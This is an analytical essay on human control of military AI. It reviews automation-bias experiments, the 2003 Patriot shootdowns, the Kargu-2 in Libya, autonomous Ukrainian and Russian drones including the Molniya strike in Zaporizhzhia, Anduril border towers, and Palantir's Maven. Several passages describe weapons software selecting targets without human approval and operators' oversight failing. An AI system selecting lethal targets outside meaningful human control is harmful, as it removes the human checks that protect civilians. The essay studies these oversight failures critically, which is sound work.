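Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) report a much more alarming result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They ran one experiment with 135 people in a university laboratory and another with 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which kind it was. A robot gave its assessment, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

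The robot disagreed with participants at random in half the rounds. When it did, they reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. In the first experiment, their initial answers were right 72 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 54 percent when the robot disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

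The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but some still gave in to it. However, nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so they couldn't learn that the robot was guessing. Those who gave in had been less sure of their first answer, rating their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who held out.

Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to make the stakes feel serious, not to copy real targeting. Once the symbols had disappeared, participants could check the robot's assessment only against their memory, whereas an operator with live video can look again. That difference, along with the cadets' greater skill at their task, probably explains much of the gap between this study's results and those of the West Point study. Holbrook's results are most relevant to an operator who gets a cropped still and a label and cannot check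 either.

### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

The best evidence from serving personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the difference, and the team found no evidence of automation bias.

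The experiment seriously challenges the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the computer proposes. But it compared advice from software with advice from officers, and people can trust software less while still approving too many bad strikes from both. Aversion to software can also be bad judgment, because refusing to hit a launcher that is about to fire on a town leads to deaths too. Shereshevsky describes the experiment as a single study with clear limitations. Its participants weren't in combat when they answered, and their caution contrasts with contested reports from Gaza that strikes were approved within seconds.

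In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested whether advice changed people's moral choices. For three months, 62 US cadets worked in a command simulation with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then used a five-step scale to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and 30 of the 62 changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

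The robot was about as persuasive as the human. It changed the minds of 20 of 41 cadets, compared with 10 of 21 for the human, although a modest difference might not show up in groups this small. Because the dilemma had no correct answer, the experiment can't show that anyone trusted the robot too much. But the law leaves the weighing of civilian harm to people, and a recommendation that contained no new facts changed how nearly half of the cadets weighed it.

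### Why people stop checking

One reason is anchoring, in which the first answer a person hears becomes the starting point for their own. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. Nobody chose the person labelled C without help, but 35 percent of those told that an AI had chosen C did the same. They explained that they trusted the AI, and several wrote that it couldn't be wrong.

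*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same errors after the experimenters took it away. An army that withdraws faulty recognition software may therefore also need to retrain the operators who used it.

People also check a machine less when it is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct alerts has little reason to study the next one closely, and skipping that check may be reasonable until conditions change. For example, an operator who learned to trust a detector at the front line might keep trusting it on a village road, where most of its alerts may be false.

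The aircraft and drone experiments don't test this loss of vigilance, because their advisers were wrong so often. A better experiment would give operators hundreds of correct alerts and then a few wrong ones, but this would take far longer than a short survey.

Workload can make careful checking impossible even for an alert operator. Suppose one person supervises six drones, and each flags a vehicle every three minutes. The operator then receives a prompt every 30 seconds on average. If a proper check takes a minute, the operator can examine only half and has to rush the rest or let them expire.

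There is little direct evidence on how people supervise automated targeting, even though companies advertise weapons that let one operator supervise four missiles or 96 drones. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, each participant managed several aircraft while an AI made recommendations. But the 32 participants came from a Facebook advertisement, and they guided aircraft past enemy fire to a landing strip rather than choosing targets.

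Automation can also reduce workload. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how, "in a perfect world", handing technical details to software would give people more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack is legal. Anduril makes a similar argument for its Bolt-M drone, but an army could use the time saved to give each operator more drones.

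### What might help

Training is the obvious remedy, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including lessons on AI, made the cadets harder to mislead. They accept that they can't prove it. The two groups took the test three years apart, and the cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets also got 77 percent of their practice answers correct, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The analysis adjusts for this difference, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill.

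Participants who knew more about AI were also not significantly better at resisting wrong advice once the analysis accounted for the other differences. If lessons on AI were the main cause, one would expect these participants to show some sign of an advantage. A much better test would be to give the lessons to a randomly chosen half of a class and then test everyone.

Cadets also switched answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been through extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. Switching more often would have been sensible if the description were reliable, but the advice was right or wrong at random whichever description the cadets read. A manufacturer's exaggerated claims about testing could mislead operators in the same way.

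Explanations had a clearer effect in the Israeli study. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports that "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and encouraged people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. That is promising, but explanations could make people more willing to accept bad advice as well as good. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation is probably most useful when it gives the operator something to check, such as the original image and the time a sensor recorded it.

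Another common suggestion is to ask operators for their own judgment before showing them the machine's. The aircraft and drone experiments did this in every round, and participants in the drone experiments still reversed most of the answers the robot disagreed with. Committing to an answer first doesn't seem to help much if the person has no evidence to go back to.

Holbrook and colleagues propose stronger measures, such as requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced over-reliance on AI, though the task was planning healthy meals. The measures would also be awkward for a drone that searches for targets, because the operator learns from the alert that the software has found something. The control station could at least ask the operator to identify the object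 in the video before showing the software's label. This would take a few seconds, which a crew hunting launchers can usually spare but a crew defending a ship against missiles may not have.

In the online drone experiment, making the machine seem less human had very little effect on how often participants changed their answers. They reversed 68 percent of their answers when a talking humanoid robot disagreed, and 65 percent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

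### From the laboratory to combat

These experiments provide good evidence that advice changes decisions, because the experimenters controlled the advice and often assigned it at random. They are much less useful for predicting how often a crew would approve a bad strike, because the participants were in no danger and their mistakes killed no one. The cadets' survey took about 12 minutes and earned them a tiny amount of course credit. Fear and exhaustion could make real operators rely more heavily on a machine, while responsibility for actual deaths could make them more careful.

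The "AI" in the aircraft and drone experiments was also a script, so the experimenters could control exactly when it was right or wrong. An operator using a current AI model, however, might be able to question it and get a detailed defence of its answer, which could expose a mistake or make it more convincing. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) cautions that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another. A finding about software that recommends targets is weak evidence about terminal guidance, where the operator has already chosen the target and the danger is that the tracker slips off it.

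In most of these tests, each person also decided alone, whereas in an army, orders and working habits affect how closely anyone checks. Kahn and colleagues point out that if staff follow procedures that place more trust in software than its accuracy justifies, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation and not from an individual's bias. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that institutions that reward speed can narrow a commander's choices before the commander notices there was a choice. The software may never display the option of waiting, or a second target farther from a village. An operator could reject every bad recommendation and still miss the best course of action. Experiments that ask people to judge one recommendation at a time can't detect this.

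### Command instead of control

Some researchers think live supervision is the wrong goal. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "meaningful human control" with a standard based on mission command. Under mission command, which many Western armies practise, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. For an autonomous weapon, a commander would set the purpose, limits and acceptable risk before launch, and the machine would act within them. Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, drew on the advance directives that patients write to tell doctors how to treat them if they can no longer speak for themselves.

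Hepworth and colleagues argue that control in the usual sense depends on radio links that an enemy can jam, and that it sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy attractive. They also argue that delegation still leaves someone responsible, because a chain of human decisions leads to every launch.

The experiments give this proposal some support. If operators with ten seconds and a poor picture mostly repeat the software's answer, their approval adds little protection. A commander with an hour to study a map could do more good by choosing an area without civilians and a short search time. But this is a reason to plan carefully whether or not an operator also approves each attack. The West Point cadets seldom let wrong advice change their answer when they had enough information to check it, and limiting command to the period before launch would remove that check.

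The main objection is that the proposal requires commanders to make judgments before launch, when they can't know the facts at the moment of attack. Mission command works with human subordinates partly because they can recognise when an order no longer makes sense. A lieutenant ordered to destroy launchers would probably hesitate on finding one next to a clinic, even if nobody had mentioned clinics. A loitering munition has a target profile, a boundary and a time limit, none of which would make it hesitate.

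Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, is unlikely to apply to machines, and that shared understanding, intent and initiative apply only in some contexts. They also recognise that in complex surroundings a machine is more likely to misinterpret its orders and exceed its limits.

Over-trust is still a danger when a commander exercises control before launch. The commander must decide how far to rely on the weapon, often using test results and the manufacturer's claims. A commander who trusts the software too much could send out a whole group of drones that nobody will check again, whereas an operator who makes the same mistake may approve one bad target.

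## Autonomous weapons in combat

The best-documented case of crews trusting an automated weapon too much is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptor missiles at hostile ones. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

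In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to intercept incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in much busier skies, and when the Army introduced it in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, writes that this changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to work through every step, and the Army became convinced that the mode worked. It then shortened training and put less experienced people at the controls.

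The Army may have overestimated Patriot's performance. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel. Bode and Watts (2021) point out in *Meaning-less Human Control* that a congressional report put the share destroyed at less than 9 percent.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

A Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

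A person therefore made the decision, but almost everything that person knew came from the software that had made the mistake. Even the unanswered query was a weak check, because the software already counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the crew needed to recognise only the ones Iraq might have.

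The inquiry also found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor view of surrounding air traffic and lacked one set of identification codes. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that it chose its own targets. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an American military news story.

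After this shooting, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. Automatic mode could stay on, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready, which gave commanders a second look at each target.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. When a launcher became ready, the system fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F-18 instead and killed its pilot.

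The officer gave an order to get ready, but because of a setting elsewhere in the system, that order launched an attack. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do. The standby arrangement was a kind of approval step, and it failed because the person operating it didn't realise that the order would approve an attack.

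Figures from the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, help explain why such a capable system made these mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot defended. Patriot engaged all nine, and the board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. The two mistaken shootings amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but because there were so few missiles, friendly aircraft accounted for 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent.

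The board considered the largely automatic procedure suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control. Its full report is classified. According to the public summary, investigators often had too little data to determine exactly what had failed.

Hawley has some interest in presenting the shootings as inevitable, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But he also reports that a senior specialist on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

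The Air Force responded by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This restored human approval but left the units dangerously exposed, because a ballistic missile can arrive before permission does. Hawley considers it lucky that Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire. The Army also began teaching operators to question the software's classifications, though similar mistakes still occurred in later tests when events departed from the planned scenario.

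### How automation changed the operator's job

Bode and Watts argue that Patriot's problems are common in air defence. In a study published with Drone Wars UK, they catalogued the automated functions of 28 air-defence systems and examined four that had shot down the wrong aircraft. They conclude that operators have moved from controlling these weapons to supervising them. Operators now do less, but their job is harder because they have to recognise within seconds when the software is wrong, often with no better information than the software has.

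They also think armies have gradually come to accept this reduced role as normal, while diplomats debate a more demanding standard of human control. Hawley's experience supports this view. American air-defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined, and he found that officials considered the requirement met if someone was sitting at the console.

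Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about what is happening around them, and can question the system's output. A well-trained crew with a full picture of the airspace might meet these conditions if it had a minute to decide, but probably not if it had only eight or ten seconds.

Their other three cases are weaker evidence about automation. The crew of the USS Vincennes trusted their system too little. In 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people, but it isn't known how much of the engagement was automatic. In 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. Iran said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts think this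 suggests the system was in manual mode, since an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software wouldn't have confused them.

Isolation may explain some of these disasters better than automation does. The Buk launcher, the Tor-M1 and the Patriot battery that hit the Tornado all lacked the wider radar picture that could have identified the aircraft. Because Bode and Watts selected cases in which something had gone wrong, their study can't establish how often automated air defence fails or whether manual control would do better. It does make a good case against stopping an investigation at "human error", especially for the F-18, where the design made a fatal misunderstanding easy.

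### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and pursued retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, UN investigators suggested that autonomous weapons had been used in the fighting. They named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using software that its manufacturer, STM, says can respond to vehicles and people.

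In the final report accompanying its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

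The panel didn't establish that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time, though many news stories interpreted the passage that way. The word "or" leaves open which weapons carried out which attacks, and the passage doesn't identify a particular autonomous strike or victim. It also doesn't settle whether any drone attacked without a link. A nearby sentence about "significant casualties" seems to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, not to the fleeing troops. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reproduces both passages.

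In an article from The Verge, also included in the case, two specialists disagree about the evidence. Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel had heavily implied that the drones used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was." He also pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute any death to one weapon.

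STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The company had a clear interest in denying this and in advertising sophisticated software. The denial and the advertising could both be true if the software recognises people but an operator still has to approve the attack.

In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu considers the argument over the first robot killing misguided. He is more concerned with whether the drone could tell fighters from civilians and recognise someone who was wounded or trying to surrender, which matters a great deal when pursuing retreating troops. Nasu thinks commanders could lawfully use such a drone in an area without civilians, but knowingly using one that can't spare people who surrender may amount to an illegal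 order to take no prisoners. Investigators would need to know what the drone's software did to judge whether this happened.

### Jamming and terminal guidance in Ukraine

A drone's radio link tends to fail near the end of an attack, because hills and buildings block the signals and any jammer mounted on the target gets closer. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a pilot 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer 500 metres from it transmit at the same power, the drone receives the jamming (10,000 ÷ 500)² = 400 times as strongly as the commands. Better antennas and rapid changes of frequency help, but the ratio still worsens as the drone approaches the target. Makers have therefore concentrated on automating the last stretch, when the pilot is most likely to lose the link.

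Ukrainian units use the Bumblebee, a drone that can complete an attack despite jamming once a person has chosen the target. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, describes it as part of a wider shift towards drones that need no human input in the final stage of an attack. A Bumblebee that attacks only what its operator has selected is semi-autonomous under the US definition.

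Hit rates are an incomplete measure of how well this works. If the tracker slips from an army lorry to a civilian one, a crew that has lost its video may record a hit. The count also leaves out cases in which the operator marked the wrong vehicle. Makers and defence ministries hold most of the data, and both have reasons to publicise good results, since makers want orders and ministries want support for the war. A more useful figure would come from having a second drone film each strike and someone outside the unit check what was hit.

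Ukraine's defence ministry describes a similar division of labour for its newer interceptor drones, which chase incoming attack drones. By the ministry's own account, reported by Outlook India, the operator selects the target and gives the order, and the interceptor carries out the rest of the interception. This arrangement is fairly easy to defend because the target has nobody on board, though debris can still fall on people below.

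Jammers also block satellite navigation. According to Ukrainian intelligence cited in IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Russia's V2U attack drone navigates instead by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. A drone that navigates this way can fly without a radio, which makes it immune to radio jamming and harder to detect. But without a radio, nobody can mark a target when the drone arrives, so the crew must either programme in the position of a fixed object before launch or let the software choose the target.

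Ukraine has also experimented with software that chooses targets. A report in June 2026 claimed that around mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" that killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed. If it is true, the crews switched on the mode and the software chose whom to kill, which the ICRC's proposed treaty would forbid. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has acknowledged more recent tests in Russian-occupied Crimea. These targeted fuel stores and military equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, and no deaths from them have been reported.

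### The strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia failed to clear an apartment building. It hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In August The New York Times reported that no pilot had been flying the drone and that software had apparently chosen its target.

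The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft made of plywood and foam. According to the newspaper's investigation, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), operators programmed it to fly to the petrol station. As it approached, the software was supposed to pick out a final target, probably the propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise. People therefore decided which kinds of object the software should look for, then chose the site and launched the drone. The software's role was to choose among the objects it found there.

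The evidence comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and other Molniyas. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. About six were flying together on 6 July, and none was transmitting. Inside the wreckage, investigators found Jetson Orin computers, small commercial devices from the American chipmaker Nvidia that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer from the drone used in the strike was unencrypted, so they could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and read code that, they said, showed which kinds of target the software would attack.

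Earlier reports make it less likely that Ukrainian officials invented the explanation after the deaths. Ukrainian units first shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). That account credits General Cherry interceptor drones, so it is also good publicity for their maker. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported on 3 July, three days before the strike, that the drones were in wide use over the region. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Nga triển khai UAV nhựa xốp dùng AI*, Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had already described a Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer and could find its own targets.

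The city's defences fit the same explanation. Tom's Hardware reports that workers have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. That would be a strange precaution against a human pilot, but it shows only what local officials believe.

However, nearly all the evidence comes from one side in the war, and Russia hasn't confirmed that the drone chose its own target. The newspaper's reporters saw and photographed Nvidia computers in two other Molniyas that had failed to explode, but Meduza notes that the article doesn't show the wreckage from the fatal strike. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed devices were its products, but this doesn't establish what they were doing.

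The missing antenna also doesn't prove automatic targeting. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without one could simply be following a programmed route. The code is much better evidence, because a drone that only followed a route wouldn't need to recognise propane tanks. But the code only shows what the software could do. This drone crashed before reaching anything it might have selected, so the point of impact can't confirm whether it had locked on to a tank.

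News reports differ in how firmly they describe the finding. Tom's Hardware reports that Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita reports that she said it would be the first such case if the findings are confirmed, which fits the evidence better.

Experts could disagree about whether the drone was an autonomous weapon even if every finding is correct. If the petrol station was the target and the software only decided which part of it to hit, the drone resembles a guided missile that picks its aim point on a building a person has chosen. If the software would have attacked a propane tank anywhere along the way, or searched for another when it found none at the station, it was selecting targets in the full sense. The code might settle this, but the public accounts don't describe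 what the drone would have done in either situation. The ICRC would probably call the drone autonomous either way, because a match with a target profile determined which object it attacked.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports analysts' concern that such drones leave machines to interpret the laws of war. That overstates what the software does, since recognising a propane tank involves no judgment about whether it is a lawful target. People had already decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city, and an ordinary petrol station is a civilian object unless it is being used to support military action. The immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been the drone's failure to fly over a building. A pilot with live video might have avoided the building, or might have hit the station and killed more people.

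The strike also shows how little control a commercial supplier may have. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it doesn't sell the Jetson Orin in Russia or design it for military use, and that it can't track devices after selling them. Ukrainian investigators have now linked the computer to four families of Russian weapons. A usage policy wouldn't have constrained whoever installed the computer in the Molniya.

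### What wreckage, video and interviews can reveal

Physical evidence best shows what a weapon couldn't do. A drone with no receiver can't receive a late order to abort, whatever its manufacturer says about human control. If investigators recover its computer intact, they can also run the software on a test bench, feed it pictures of tanks, lorries and people, and record which ones it targets. They would learn more about the weapon this way than from reading the code alone.

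Attacks by drones with both a radio and a search mode, like the Kargu-2 as its maker advertised it, are harder to investigate because the wreckage could look the same whether or not an operator approved the target. The selected mode may be stored only in temporary memory, which is lost when the power fails, and the explosion usually destroys the permanent memory. If a chip survives, encryption may make it unreadable. Even a saved setting might be the default, which the crew had changed before or during the flight.

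Video from the ground has the same limitation. Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 attacking autonomously looks exactly like one under manual control. Footage from the operator's screen is more useful, because it can show someone marking a target and how long they looked at it. But armies choose which clips to release, and a clip that starts after the software has locked on leaves out the decision. Recordings of radio traffic can show that nobody was steering a drone at a given moment, but they can't rule out that someone chose the target before launch.

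Interviews can fill some of these gaps, since only the people involved know what they meant to do. The F-18 shooting is hard to understand without knowing that the officer intended only to prepare. But crews may fear punishment, and commanders or makers may want to exaggerate how advanced a weapon is or how closely people supervised it. Their accounts are most convincing when investigators can check them against records made at the time.

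The British inquiry into the Tornado had unusually good access to evidence. Investigators had the jet's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from both countries' personnel, and the US Army cooperated. Yet the published summary doesn't state whether the battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. Outsiders investigating a strike in Ukraine or Libya can't expect similar help, because the army that holds the control station's records is usually the one they suspect of breaking the law.

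## Surveillance and targeting software in use

Decision-support systems help people decide whom to pursue or what to attack. The software leaves no wreckage, and a missile used in the attack may be an ordinary one that flies to fixed coordinates, so investigators have to work out the human role from databases, contracts and staff who are willing to talk. The best-known products come from two American companies, Anduril and Palantir. Anduril's surveillance towers direct border agents towards people and vehicles, while Palantir's Maven Smart System helps officers find targets and assign weapons to them.

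### Anduril's towers on the US border

An Anduril tower scans remote land with radar. When something moves, the tower points a camera at it, and software classifies it as a person, an animal or a vehicle, tracks it and sends an alert. The software classifies it "without operator intervention", according to a privacy analysis by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) quoted by the digital-rights group EFF. A Border Patrol agent then looks at the alert. When CBP made the towers a permanent programme in 2020, it said agents would have the opportunity to make the final decision about what the object was and whether it posed a threat, Construction Dive reported.

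Anduril (2019) called this design "human in the loop" in written answers that the campaign group Privacy International published. On the border, the phrase means only that an agent reviews what the software flags. The agent can dismiss a false alert but can't correct a missed detection, because a person whom the software mistakes for a cow may never appear on the agent's screen.

The labels are also very basic. Anduril said that the software sorts objects into types and doesn't identify individuals, so a "person" could be a smuggler, a hiker or the rancher who owns the land. Where smugglers are rare, most alerts will probably concern somebody or something else. Agents have to determine what triggered each alert, but they can usually go and look before they act.

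US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has more than 350 of Anduril's standard towers and ordered over 200 long-range ones in December 2025, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers*. EFF (2026) reports that the GAO found the Department of Homeland Security plans to expand from 830 surveillance towers to 2,300 by 2034, at a cost of about $1 billion.

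In 2025 Congress set aside $6 billion for border towers on condition that CBP certify them as autonomous, and at first only Anduril's qualified, according to Particle.news' *Trump Law Locks $6 Billion Border Tower Budget*. This condition requires a minimum level of automation, unlike most rules on weapons, which try to guarantee some human involvement. Competitors have responded by adding AI to their own towers. Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) describes plans to upgrade 148 existing camera towers in 2026 and add 50 new ones.

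The number of towers CBP has bought is much easier to find than the error rate of their software. In 2024 a leaked memo revealed that about a third of an older group of towers, from the contractor GDIT, were ineffective. Government Technology reports that an official blamed outdated equipment and overdue repairs, and that GDIT said its contract didn't cover monitoring or maintenance. This is evidence about upkeep, not image recognition, and it doesn't concern Anduril's products. But agents can't tell a broken tower from a working one that misses people, because neither sends an alert. CBP could cheaply measure how often the software misses people by having volunteers walk past the towers at known times, by day and at night.

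Limiting the areas the towers monitor is another form of oversight. Anduril wrote in 2019 that sensor scans typically excluded populated areas such as roads and cities. These exclusions are software settings that can be switched off. EFF objects that the network now monitors towns, backyards and school playgrounds, and it calculates that a camera at one site in San Clemente, California, could cover the whole city if CBP installed the long-range maritime model.

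CBP wants to automate more of its surveillance. Only one of the 12 components in its surveillance system was autonomous in 2024, and the agency aimed for nine, according to an analysis of its records by The Markup (2024). Under the Border Patrol's strategy for 2024 to 2028, quoted by The Intercept (2025), autonomous technology is expected to detect, identify and classify "potential threats" and then track them. In a press release reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Deploys 300th Autonomous Surveillance Tower (AST), Advancing Capability for Border Security* (2024), Anduril says its towers give operators "decision points, not noise". Such filtering helps operators who would otherwise have to watch the desert for eight hours, but it also means that the software determines what counts as noise.

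### How Maven turns a detection into a strike

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main industry partner. The project still trains image-recognition models, and staff view the models' findings, along with much other information, on a platform called the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that the platform probably has around 80,000 users, based partly on Palantir's claims about growth. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defence ordered that the platform become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

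Maven collects data from many sources, 179 of them at US Central Command in 2024, and displays them on one map. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. When a user selects a target, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons to strike it. The user can compare these by distance, fuel and time to strike, then pick one, order the strike and watch the result on the same platform. Before Maven, staff used eight or nine separate systems for this, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

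CSIS takes these steps largely from the Pentagon's public demonstrations, which are better evidence of what the screen looks like than of how approval works. The demonstrated sequence doesn't include a lawyer, a no-strike list or an estimate of civilian harm, although American doctrine calls for all of them. Staff may carry out those checks elsewhere or earlier, but an observer couldn't tell from the interface whether they had.

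Maven also includes large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Staff can use them to answer questions about the battlefield, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An unnamed official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* estimated that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

The best public measure of the platform's speed comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the exercises don't establish that. They measured how much work the cell got through, and a cell could match its predecessor's output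 while making more mistakes. A better argument for the claim starts from the recollection of Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data. If Maven gathers the data, analysts could spend more time on each target, unless commanders ask for more targets instead.

According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. CSIS reports that the platform has improved dramatically since then but gives no newer error rate.

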